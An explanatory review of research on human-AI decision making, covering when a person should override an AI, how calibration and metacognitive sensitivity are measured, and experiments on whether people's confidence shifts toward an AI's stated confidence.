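# Human confidence converging toward an AI's expressed confidence

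## Why does overriding an AI well depend on one's own confidence?

In AI-assisted decision making, a person judges a case, sees an AI's answer, and then makes a final decision. Suppose a radiologist concludes that an MRI scan of a knee shows a lesion, but an AI analyzes the same scan and outputs "no lesion" with a probability of 70%. The radiologist must then decide whether to keep the diagnosis, usually without being able to check on the spot which answer is right.

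Convergence is the movement of a person's confidence toward the confidence an AI expresses. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports it among people who guessed strangers' incomes alongside an AI. It could matter to the radiologist because the decision to override the software depends mostly on the radiologist's sense of how likely the diagnosis is to be right.

In this literature, self-confidence is the probability a person states that their own judgment on a given case is correct, not a personality trait. Li and colleagues collected it with a slider running from 51% to 100%. AI confidence is the AI's stated probability that one of its answers is correct, or the certainty it expresses in words. Accuracy describes a whole set of answers, so an AI that is right on 80% of scans may state 95% confidence on one scan and 55% on the next. The first judgment is the answer and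 confidence a person gives before seeing the AI's answer, and the final judgment is the answer and confidence they give afterwards. A beneficial override happens when the person rejects a wrong answer from the AI and gives a correct one.

### The override rule

Let h be the probability that the person is right about a case and a the probability that the AI is. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Four outcomes are possible:

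| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | ha | h(1 − a) |
| Person wrong | a(1 − h) | (1 − h)(1 − a) |

On a yes-or-no question, two parties who disagree cannot both be right or both be wrong. A disagreement therefore leaves only the two cells in which exactly one of them is right, and the person's share of those is

P(person right, given disagreement) = h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

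This exceeds one half when h(1 − a) > a(1 − h), which simplifies to h > a. So if a missed lesion and a false alarm are equally bad, the person should override the AI when their own chance of being right is higher than the AI's, and defer when it is lower.

Suppose the radiologist has a 75% chance of being right on this scan and the software has a 70% chance. The probability that only the radiologist is right is 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225, and the probability that only the software is right is 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175. After a disagreement, the radiologist is therefore right with probability 0.225 / 0.400, or 0.56, and should override the software. If the radiologist had only a 53% chance, the two probabilities would be 0.159 and 0.329, so the radiologist would be right with probability 0.33 after a disagreement and should defer. Even when overriding is correct, the disagreement should make the radiologist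 a good deal less confident, as the drop from 75% to 56% in the first case shows.

Clinical data fit the formula quite well. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) tabulates seven studies in which medical professionals gave a first judgment, saw an AI's answer and gave a final judgment. In one of them, 12 radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time and the AI was right 80% of the time, so the formula predicts that the radiologists would be right in 44% of disagreements. They were right in 223 of 507, or 44%.

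They kept their own answer in 440 of those 507 disagreements but were right in only 202 of the 440. Their final accuracy was 77%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given 80%. Campagner and colleagues define Human Correction as the condition that an override is more likely to be right than wrong. They prove that when the AI is more accurate than the person, and people change their answers only after a disagreement, the combination is more accurate than either alone if and only if Human Correction holds. It did not hold here, since 202 overrides were beneficial and 238 were harmful.

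The cut-off at h = a holds more generally than the formula. However much the two parties' mistakes overlap, the share of cases in which only the person is right, minus the share in which only the AI is right, always equals h − a. Shared mistakes affect how often the parties disagree and how strongly the disagreements favor one of them, but which party is more likely to be right still depends only on whether h or a is larger, provided h and a describe the kind of case at hand.

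### Estimating h

That proviso matters because the radiologist isn't told h. A career average may be available, but relying on it would mean acting the same way in every disagreement, so a radiologist who is less accurate than the software overall would never override it. To override well, the radiologist needs an estimate of h for this scan. Self-confidence is that estimate, and it can be good or bad in two separate respects.

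Calibration is agreement between the level of confidence and the rate of being right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, illustrate it with a weather forecaster: if rain follows on 60% of the days given a 60% chance, the forecaster is well calibrated. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

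ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. An ECE of zero is perfect. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, the weights |Bₘ| / N keep a nearly empty bin from counting as much as a full one. The measure comes from machine learning, where *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted it as its main metric, crediting earlier work by Naeini and colleagues. Li and colleagues applied it to people, with four bins and 40 answers per person in each stage of their experiment. With only about ten answers per bin, one lucky guess can shift a bin's accuracy by ten percentage points, so a single person's ECE is a rough figure.

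Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, whatever its overall level. One common measure is AUROC2, the area under the "type 2" receiver operating characteristic curve. For every confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers at or above the threshold against the share of wrong answers at or above it. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, interpret this area for AI systems as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

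The two properties can differ widely. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each answer 20 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 14 right.

| | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 20 | 14 |
| Ben | 95% | 10 | 9 |
| Ben | 85% | 10 | 5 |

Ana's confidence matches her accuracy exactly, so her ECE is 0. But she gives every answer the same confidence, so every comparison of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie and her AUROC2 is 0.5. Ben is overconfident by 0.05 in the upper bin and 0.35 in the lower, so his ECE is 0.20. But he gives the higher confidence to 9 of his 14 right answers and only 1 of his 6 wrong ones, so his AUROC2 is 0.74.

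Now give both of them an AI that is right 70% of the time on every question, with independent errors. Ana can't improve by using it, because her h equals a in every disagreement. She ends up at 70% whether she always overrides, always defers or tosses a coin. Ben could reach 80% by keeping his answer when he feels 95% sure and taking the AI's when he feels 85% sure. He is right 90% of the time in the first case but only 50% in the second, where the AI is still right 70% of the time. But if he takes his confidence at face value, he overrides every time and stays at 70%, because 95% and 85% are both higher than the AI's 70%.

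Overriding an AI well thus takes both calibration and sensitivity, and Ben's problem is much easier to fix than Ana's. Someone who showed him his record could teach him to read "95" as 90 and "85" as 50, which would bring his ECE to zero without changing how his answers rank by confidence. Relabeling can't help Ana, because her confidence doesn't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. Li and Steyvers draw the same contrast for AI systems, where engineers can often correct calibration after training but typically have to change the model or its training to improve sensitivity.

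AUROC2 is unaffected by a person's general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings, which *Measuring metacognitive performance* counts as its key advantage over a simple correlation of confidence with accuracy. But Fleming and Lau point out that the same person will tend to score higher on an easy task than on a hard one, so a change in AUROC2 between two conditions is hard to interpret unless accuracy stayed the same. An overall self-rating cannot measure sensitivity at all. In an example from *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a person who correctly believes they matched 75% of face-name pairs counts as calibrated, but may have no idea which pairs they got wrong.

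Ben's 90% is his record on all questions where he felt 95% sure, but the override rule requires his record on the ones the AI disputes. He could safely use the first in place of the second if his errors were independent of the AI's. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, without independence, any fixed rule for combining two parties' calibrated probabilities into one yes-or-no answer does worse than the less accurate party in some settings, unless the rule practically always follows the same party. This is because confidence that is calibrated across all cases need not be calibrated across the cases where the other party disagrees, unless it is complete certainty. A radiologist may be right on 75% of the scans marked "75%" but on far fewer of those the software disputes, if the software is good at identifying the lesions the radiologist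 mixes up. The remedy is to keep a record of who turned out to be right when the two differed.

### What the estimate has to contain

People's confidence is related to their accuracy, but often only weakly. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* measured this relationship in people making judgements with guidance, using meta-d′, which is zero when confidence is unrelated to correctness. It averaged 0.13 with AI guidance and 0.09 with human guidance. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people estimate the direction of moving dots, rate their chance of being accurate and then see an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence. In the first of their two experiments, mean confidence was 69% and accuracy was 46%, despite feedback after every trial.

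People who judged their own accuracy better also made better use of advice. Zonca and colleagues computed the best possible use of each piece of advice, and participants with higher metacognitive sensitivity and less overconfidence came closer to it. The link with sensitivity held after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, found a similar pattern without an AI. Among 16 pairs of people, those with higher average sensitivity gained more from deciding together, in a task that held each member's accuracy near 71%. Both results are correlations, and neither study manipulated how well people judged their own accuracy.

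Li and Steyvers gave each of 110 people one of five AI assistants for a task of picking the most common dot color. Four of the assistants were right 66% of the time and differed only in sensitivity, which is how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. As sensitivity rose from 0.50 to 0.99, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 78%. People also reached 78% with an assistant that was right only 55% of the time but had a sensitivity of 0.99. The experiment varied how informative the AI's confidence was, not the person's, but overriding well depends on comparing the two, and case-by-case information about either one helps a lot.

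Clinical counts show that doctors chose when to override an AI well in one setting and poorly in another. In the knee study, the radiologists were right in 44% of all disagreements with the AI and in 46% of those where they kept their own answer, so their choice of when to insist was barely better than random. In another study that Campagner and colleagues tabulated, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips. They were right in 58% of all disagreements but in 79% of those where they kept their own answer, and their final accuracy of 80% was higher than both their 77% without the AI and the AI's 73%. The counts don't include the doctors' confidence, and the tasks and AIs differed, so they cannot establish that the endoscopists chose better because they assessed themselves better.

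In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) consider a version of the override rule for software that routes each case to a person or a model. The software sends the case to the person when their chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its top answer. If the model makes ideal use of the information it has, a person can beat it only by knowing something it doesn't, as a doctor may after years of caring for the same patient. The routing software lacks that knowledge too, so it cannot reliably tell when the person is more likely to be right.

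Real models fall short of the ideal, and a person may also do better than the software by reading the same scan more accurately. In both cases, the advantage can guide an override only if it shows up in the person's own confidence. The radiologist's 75% is useful because it reflects something about this knee that the software's 70% does not. If the radiologist simply picked up the software's confidence each time, the rule would give exactly one half in every disagreement.

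## Do people's confidence levels move toward the AI's?

The main evidence that people pick up an AI's confidence is the income-guessing experiment by Li and colleagues. They recruited 270 adults in the United States through an online platform and asked them to guess whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. For each stranger, participants saw a short profile from a census dataset listing age, years of education, type of employer, occupation, marital status, gender, race and weekly working hours. The task takes no special knowledge, but it is hard, and participants working without help were right about 64% of the time.

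Each participant judged 120 profiles in three stages of 40, working alone in stages 1 and 3 and with an AI in stage 2. The AI was a random forest, a machine-learning model that pools the outputs of many decision trees. Li and colleagues hand-picked the stage 2 profiles so that the AI was right on 32 of the 40 (80%), which made it considerably more accurate than the typical participant. Its confidence varied from profile to profile but averaged 80.4%, close to its accuracy.

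In stage 2, participants entered their own answer and confidence for each profile before seeing the AI's answer to it, so they could not simply copy the AI's confidence for that profile. If the AI's confidence influenced these first judgments, the influence must have come from profiles they had already seen it judge.

After the first judgment, participants in the advisor arrangement saw the AI's answer and gave a final judgment. In the peer arrangement, the software adopted whichever answer came with the higher confidence and broke ties at random. In the supervisor arrangement, the AI's answer was always final and participants only watched. Half the people in each arrangement were told after every profile, in all three stages, whether they had been right, and in stage 2 they were also told whether the AI had been right. This made six groups of 45. Li and colleagues paid everyone $6, plus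 $2 for each stage with more than 90% of answers right. In the peer arrangement, the bonus also gave participants a reason to report their confidence carefully, because the stage 2 bonus depended on the final answers, and confidence decided whose answer became final.

### The gap shrank

To measure convergence, Li and colleagues averaged each person's self-confidence over the 40 profiles in a stage and took its distance from the AI's average:

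gap = |person's mean self-confidence in the stage − 80.4%|

They used 80.4% for all three stages, although the AI was present only in stage 2. If someone's average confidence rose from 70% in stage 1 to 74% in stage 2, their gap would shrink from 10.4 points to 6.4. If it fell from 90% to 86%, the gap would shrink from 9.6 points to 5.6. Both count as convergence. The measure captures only a person's general level of confidence, not which answers they felt surer of, so someone who entered 80% for every profile would have almost no gap, even though the AI's confidence varied between profiles.

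The gap between people's confidence and the AI's shrank when the AI was introduced. After the AI was removed, the gap was still smaller than it had been at the start. The table gives the changes as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary.

| Change in the gap | All participants | Without feedback | With feedback |
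|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 to stage 2 | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.32 |
| Stage 1 to stage 3 | −0.30 | −0.41 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Stage 2 to stage 3 | +0.12 | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.13 (not significant) |

Across all participants, all three changes were statistically significant, and about 70% of the initial drop remained in stage 3. The shift toward the AI's confidence was modest. In the advisor groups, the gap in stage 2 averaged 7.9 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If gaps varied about as much in the other groups and stages, a drop of 0.42 standard deviations is a little over two percentage points. Most people were still well below the AI's confidence, so an average gap of 7.9 points puts typical self-confidence in the low or mid seventies.

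Accuracy didn't change across the stages (p = 0.87), so people did not become more confident because they were getting better at the task. Li and colleagues also found that more accurate participants' confidence was not noticeably closer to the AI's in stage 2 (r = −0.07) or stage 3 (r = −0.06), and they conclude that a person's own accuracy does not influence convergence. That conclusion goes a bit far, because the correlations concern how close people ended up, and someone who started near 80.4% could end up close to it without moving.

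The arrangement made no detectable difference. Participants who only watched the AI decide showed much the same pattern as those who took its advice. Li and colleagues see this as indirect support for the idea that people imitate the confidence they observe. With 90 people in each arrangement, though, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

Feedback made a small difference. The interaction between stage and feedback, which tests whether the gap changed differently for people who got feedback than for people who didn't, was significant (p = 0.024). Its partial eta squared was 0.014, meaning that it accounts for about 1.4% of the variation left over by the other effects in the analysis. Li and colleagues' explanation is that feedback pulls self-confidence toward the person's own accuracy, which for most participants meant away from the AI's confidence. A participant who is right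 64% of the time learns of about 14 mistakes in every 40 profiles, which is hard to reconcile with 80% confidence.

With feedback, the gap in stage 3 no longer differed significantly from the gap in stage 1 (p = 0.092). This is only weak evidence that feedback removes the after-effect, because the gap was still an estimated 0.18 standard deviations smaller than in stage 1. Li and colleagues properly corrected for multiple comparisons, but without that correction the p-value would have been about 0.01. By these estimates, somewhat more than half of the initial drop remained in stage 3 with feedback, compared with nearly four-fifths without it.

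### Convergence or a general rise in confidence?

People's average confidence was thus closer to 80.4% in stages 2 and 3 than in stage 1. The design provides only weak evidence that the AI's confidence caused this change, because no group went through all three stages without an AI, and every participant saw the same AI with the same average confidence.

This is a serious problem because 245 of the 270 participants were less confident than the AI on average in stage 2, and only 25 were more confident. Anything that made people generally more confident would have moved almost all of them toward 80.4%, whatever the AI's confidence had been. If everyone's confidence rose by three points and nobody crossed the AI's level, 245 gaps would shrink by three points and 25 would widen by three. The average gap would then fall by 2.4 points, which is roughly the size of the drop in the experiment.

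Li and colleagues acknowledge this confound and give an example. In the peer arrangement, the more confident answer won, so participants who wanted their own answer to count had a reason to report higher confidence. This incentive can't fully explain the increase, because participants in the supervisor arrangement had nothing to gain from reporting higher confidence and showed no detectably different pattern. But confidence might have gone up for other reasons.

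One possible explanation is practice. By stage 2, participants had already judged 40 profiles, and people can become more confident at a task without getting better at it. In *Effectiveness of adults' spontaneous exploration while perceiving affordances for squeezing through doorways*, which involved no advisor, participants' confidence rose slightly over three blocks of ten trials in every condition, although the doorways were the same widths each time. But in *Random Feedback Makes Listeners Tone-Deaf*, where participants judged melodies, the control group's confidence did not change over four blocks. When Li and colleagues plotted a running average of the gap across profiles, it fell at stage 2, which fits the AI's arrival better than a gradual practice effect. However, the profiles changed at the same point, which could also explain the drop.

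The change of profiles is another possible cause. In each stage, every participant saw the same 40 profiles in random order, and only the stage 2 set had to give the AI a particular accuracy. If those profiles looked clearer than the ones in stage 1, confidence would have risen even without an AI. Participants' accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that the profiles weren't much easier, but a profile can look clear and still mislead. This explanation is less likely because stage 3 used a third set and the gap was still smaller than in stage 1, so both later sets would have to have looked easier than the first. Li and colleagues note that they did not control for difficulty within the stages. Rotating the sets, so that each appeared in stage 1 for some people and in stage 2 or 3 for others, would have removed this doubt.

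Having a partner may also raise people's confidence, however confident the partner is. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people working in pairs or small groups became more confident, in several cases without becoming more accurate. Those partners were human, but participants may have found an AI partner similarly reassuring.

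Then there is agreement. In the advisor groups, participants' first and final answers both matched the AI's on 69% of profiles. For people without feedback, this was the only outside evidence of how well they were doing, and it was flattering. Suppose a participant takes the AI to be right 80% of the time and assumes that its mistakes are independent of their own. If the participant's accuracy is h, the two should agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

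0.8h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.2 + 0.6h

Setting this equal to 0.69 gives h = 0.82. The participant would conclude that they were right on 82% of profiles, when the true figure was around 64%. The estimate is too high because it assumes that the participant's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If they were, a person with 64% accuracy and an AI with 80% accuracy would agree on only 58% of profiles, so the observed 69% means that they tended to be wrong about the same ones. Participants surely didn't solve equations, but even a rough sense that they usually agreed with the AI, and so must be good at the task, would raise their confidence on later profiles. This would also explain why feedback weakened the effect, since people who know whether they were right have less need to judge themselves by agreement.

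In that last case the AI causes the shift, and its confidence may contribute by making the AI look accurate. But the participant isn't matching the AI's confidence. An AI that gave the same answers without confidence figures might have much the same effect.

### The confident people who moved down

Li and colleagues argue that the shift can't be due only to the AI boosting people's confidence. Their plot of each person's confidence across the stages shows that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, while people who started out less confident became more so. This argument would be right if people's confidence were perfectly steady apart from any general boost.

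However, a person's average confidence in stage 1 reflects partly their usual level and partly chance, such as their mood or how those particular profiles struck them. Chance has usually raised the averages of people who score very high in stage 1, so their next averages will tend to be lower. Likewise, people who start very low will tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens without any outside influence.

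*The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* (Yu and Chen, 2015) showed that regression to the mean can look like social influence. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces on a scale from 1 to 8. After each rating, the researchers told them that the average rating from a group of other students was on the screen but hidden from them. The computer had made up this group rating, which was equal to the student's own or up to three points higher or lower. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again. An analysis using an earlier conformity study's method found that their ratings had moved toward the group ratings they had never seen (p < 0.001).

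The reason is that a face with a very high first rating was likely to get a lower group rating, because there was little room above it. Very high ratings also tend to be lower the second time. When Yu and Chen controlled for the first rating in a regression, the apparent conformity disappeared, with the coefficient for the group rating falling from 0.082 to 0.005.

Regression to the mean would probably be weaker in the income experiment, because an average over 40 judgments is much steadier than a single rating. It also can't explain the main result by itself. If the overall distribution of confidence stays the same, then for everyone who drifts in from the extremes someone else drifts out, and the average gap doesn't change. But a general rise combined with regression to the mean can produce both findings. The expected confidence of a person in stage 2 is

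m₂ + r(x − m₁)

where x is the person's average in stage 1, m₁ and m₂ are the group averages in the two stages, and r is the correlation between people's confidence in the two stages, assuming that the spread is equal in both. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that practice lifts the group average from 70% to 73% and that r is 0.8. Then someone who averaged 60% in stage 1 can expect to average 65% in stage 2, and someone who averaged 95% can expect 93%. Everyone who started above 85% should come down slightly, on average, and everyone below 85% should go up. Confident people fall, unconfident people rise and the average gap shrinks, all without any influence from the AI.

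More statistics on the same data won't settle the matter. Yu and Chen could separate conformity from regression to the mean because faces with the same first rating had received different group ratings. In the income experiment, people with the same confidence in stage 1 were also at the same distance from the AI, so controlling for starting confidence leaves no variation in distance to study. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* used a permutation analysis, comparing real human pairs with randomly formed ones, to check that the match in confidence would not appear between just any two people. That check can't help here because everyone had the same AI partner, so reshuffling the partners would change nothing.

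The remaining option is a control group, one of the remedies Yu and Chen recommend. Experiments on human pairs often have one. In one condition, Blanchard and colleagues had participants answer every question twice without contact with their partner, which shows how much answers and confidence change through repetition alone. They also describe an earlier experiment by Bang and colleagues, in which partners reported more similar confidence when they could see each other's ratings than when they worked in isolation. These results make it reasonable to suspect that people match an AI's confidence too, but they concern human partners, and the income experiment had no comparable control group.

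Some later accounts credit Li and colleagues with a stronger design than they had. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, says that participants "who had interacted with high-confidence AI" stayed more confident afterwards, which wrongly implies that others had worked with a less confident one. Koch also calls the transfer of confidence a robust mechanism, citing this experiment and a study of over-reliance on AI advice. *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (NUS Computing, 2025) likewise reports that people take on an AI's high or low confidence, even though most of the researchers work at that school. It also reverses the order of events in stage 2, saying that participants made their own predictions after seeing the AI's. That order would make the result far less surprising, because participants could have copied the number they had just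 seen.

Testing a less confident AI as well would have been very useful. If people match an AI's confidence, an AI that averaged 60% should have lowered most of these participants' confidence, while practice or clearer-looking profiles would still have raised it.

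## Is the AI's stated certainty what causes the shift?

A direct test would have two groups do the income task with AIs that gave identical answers but stated different confidence, say 60% on average in one group and 90% in the other. Identical answers would make the AIs equally accurate and equally likely to agree with participants. If participants were assigned to the groups at random, practice, clearer-looking profiles and the comfort of having a partner would affect both groups alike. Any difference in self-confidence between the groups would then have to come from the AI's stated confidence.

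This design always gives at least one group a badly calibrated AI. If both AIs are right 80% of the time but state different levels of confidence on average, at most one of those averages can match 80%. Participants who receive feedback may notice the mismatch and start ignoring the AI's stated confidence.

The choice of outcome matters as much as random assignment. Researchers can record whether people accept the advice, how confident they are in their final judgment, or how confident they are in first judgments on later cases. Convergence, as Li and colleagues measured it, concerns first judgments. The AI's stated confidence should affect acceptance and final confidence even if nobody picks up its general level of confidence, because it is evidence about the case. Suppose someone is 70% sure of an answer, and a well-calibrated AI with independent errors agrees. The probability that the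 answer is right becomes

ha / [ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)]

Suppose a person is 70% confident in one of two possible answers and the AI agrees. If their judgments are independent and well calibrated, the probability that they are right is 0.78 when the AI is 60% confident and 0.95 when it is 90% confident. A person who reasons well should become more confident in both cases, and much more so in the second. Someone who matches the AI would instead drop from 70% toward 60% in the first case. The AI's confidence on one question isn't evidence about the answer to the next, so good reasoning of this kind can't explain a change in the person's initial confidence on the next question.

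### Accepting the advice

People rely heavily on an AI's stated confidence when they decide whether to take its advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI that stated high, moderate or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence was appropriate on eight puzzles (high when it was right or low when it was wrong), reversed on seven, and moderate on the other five.

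Advice with appropriate confidence raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, and advice with inappropriate confidence raised it by only 2. Fregosi and colleagues report the errors behind this gap as odds, which convert to the following percentages:

| Situation | AI highly confident | AI slightly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first, AI wrong: person ends up wrong | 32% | 12% |
| Person wrong at first, AI right: person ends up wrong | 35% | 86% |

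The gaps are large, especially in the second row, but the AI's confidence may not be their only cause. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same label on each. The puzzles where the AI was right but only slightly confident may have had solutions that were hard to recognize as correct. People would then have rejected the advice more often whatever the label. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order and fixed items may have distorted the results.

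Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in their fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could open. Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was lower. But the certainty came from the model's own processing of the evidence, and conflicting documents can lower it. Since 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, many of them could see the conflict too. Participants said they had based 68% of their decisions on the evidence and 31% on the AI's certainty.

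*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest manipulation of stated certainty. In the experiment, 304 people judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, then judged each again after reading an AI's response to it. A language model wrote every response in three tones without changing its content. The hedged version used phrases like "I'm not sure", the emphatic version used words like "undoubtedly", and the plain version used neither. Any claim could appear in any tone, and the AI's answers to the factual claims were always correct, so its tone was unrelated to its accuracy.

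Hedging makes an AI less persuasive. Plain responses roughly doubled the odds that people would change sides, compared with hedged ones. Emphatic responses had no significant effect on whether people changed sides, so extra emphasis doesn't necessarily make an AI more persuasive.

### Confidence in the final judgment

Wu and colleagues also measured how far each response moved people's beliefs. Participants set a slider from 0% (certainly false) to 100% (certainly true), but could not choose exactly 50%. Someone who moved from 60% to 75% after the AI supported a claim had a shift of +15, and a move the other way counted as negative. The average shift was 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones.

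Wu and colleagues call the plain tone "medium confidence" and conclude that moderate confidence persuades best. That label is a little misleading, because a flat statement with a source can sound quite sure. The order of the top two tones is also less certain than the rest of the ranking. The researchers compared each with the hedged tone but not with each other, and the 2.4-point gap between them is only about two standard errors. Still, emphatic responses did not move people most, as they should have if people simply took on the certainty they heard.

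Another result looks more like matching. People moved against the AI's position after 23% of hedged responses, compared with about 17.5% of responses in each of the other tones. If someone is 90% sure that a claim is true, reads a hedged "true" and drops to 80%, they count as moving against the AI, even though they have moved toward its level of certainty. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that hedging makes people distrust the AI. Some participants also misread which side the AI was on, but this happened about equally often in all three tones, so it can't explain the extra movement after hedged responses.

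Warren and colleagues found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain (F(1, 207) = 27.9, partial eta squared 0.12). The effect was modest, with confidence averaging about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI was right had an even smaller effect (partial eta squared 0.03). However, people may have felt less sure when the AI was less certain simply because the evidence was less clear.

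In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) varied whether people could see the AI's uncertainty rather than how certain the AI was. They randomly assigned 192 people to one of four versions of an AI assistant for difficult medical questions. All four gave the same eight answers, half of them wrong. One version showed no uncertainty. Another showed a single score for the whole answer, and a third shaded individual words by how uncertain the model was about them. The fourth, which the researchers call relation-level, showed a diagram that broke the answer into supporting and opposing arguments, with an uncertainty score for each.

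| Uncertainty shown | Confidence in own final answer (1–5) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.25 |
| For individual words | 4.16 |
| For the whole answer | 4.09 |
| For each argument | 3.96 |

Compared with showing no uncertainty, the whole-answer score significantly lowered self-confidence by 0.23 standard deviations, and the diagram significantly lowered it by 0.40. An exploratory analysis of the same data estimated self-confidence at 4.09 with the diagram and 4.28 with no uncertainty shown, a smaller drop. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

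People became less sure of themselves when they saw how unsure the AI was. However, the diagram also showed them arguments against the AI's answer, and reading counterarguments can lower confidence even without scores. The whole-answer score came without counterarguments, and its effect was smaller. No group saw the same answers with artificially high or low scores, so the experiment can't show whether self-confidence follows the level of the AI's confidence.

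### Confidence in the first judgment

None of these four experiments tested whether the AI's stated confidence changes the confidence people have before they see its advice.

| Experiment | What varied | Random? | Acceptance | Final confidence | First-judgment confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fregosi and colleagues | Confidence label | No, preset for each puzzle | Analyzed | Used only in a reliance score | Used only in a reliance score |
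| Warren and colleagues | Certainty percentage | No, tied to the claim | Analyzed | Analyzed | Not collected |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Display of uncertainty | Yes | Analyzed | Analyzed | Not collected |
| Wu and colleagues | Tone | Yes | Analyzed | Analyzed as belief strength | Used only as a baseline |

Fregosi and colleagues couldn't answer this question with their data because all their participants saw the same sequence of labels. Wu and colleagues gave each participant an even mix of tones, so the AI was equally confident overall for everyone. Their data might still allow a partial check. If the AI's confidence on one question affects people's confidence on the next, they should start the next question with stronger beliefs after an emphatic response than after a hedged one. A stronger test would give each participant a single tone throughout and compare the groups' first judgments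 near the end. Researchers have already set the confidence of simulated human partners in this way.

### Advice from an AI that states no confidence

Advice can raise people's confidence even without any stated certainty. In *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* (2022), 458 people classified images with no advice, with AI advice, or with AI advice plus the AI's certainty. Advice tended to make people overconfident in their final decisions, and showing the AI's certainty reduced this effect, which suggests that stated certainty was not the main cause of the increase in confidence.

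One possible reason is that people assume an AI is confident unless it indicates otherwise. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) showed people a series of choices made by another person and by a machine, and asked how confident each had seemed. Neither stated any confidence. In the first experiment, the person and a robot had to pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and the same statistical rules generated both sets of answers and response times. Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46.

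The difference persisted when Colombatto and Fleming removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a computer algorithm (57 against 48). It was smaller in a quiz about which countries have larger populations (63 against 59). There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face. This suggests that people attribute more confidence to machines on tasks they think machines do well.

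Another experiment by Colombatto and Fleming directly supports this explanation. Participants watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, gave no feedback on their answers, and asked participants to rate how confident each algorithm was. Participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident, at 59 compared with 55. Because the researchers had created the difference in reputation, they could conclude that beliefs about accuracy affect how confident an AI seems.

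An AI that shows no figures is therefore not a neutral control condition. If people assume it is 90% sure, showing them "70%" would lower their estimate of its certainty, which might explain why displaying certainty reduced overconfidence in the image task. The medical experiment gives this idea little support, though. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference between the four groups' confidence in the AI's answers, and in an exploratory analysis that confidence was higher with the argument diagram (3.52) than with no uncertainty shown (3.24). Colombatto and Fleming did not test whether the confidence people attributed to a machine changed their confidence in themselves.

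Believing that an adviser is a machine can also have its own effects. In another of Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, participants could change their answers after seeing advice that contradicted them. The odds that they did so were about four times as high when the advice was attributed to an algorithm as when it was attributed to a person.

Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert*, asked 273 people to estimate teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Olympics and measured their self-confidence. For each match, participants saw either no suggestion or a probability that the researchers had produced and randomly labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Participants were more confident with a suggestion than without one, and their confidence was 0.1 points higher on a six-point scale with the AI label than with the expert label. This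 small difference came from field hockey, where it was 0.29 points, while football and handball showed no significant difference. The label didn't significantly change how far people's estimates moved toward the suggestion.

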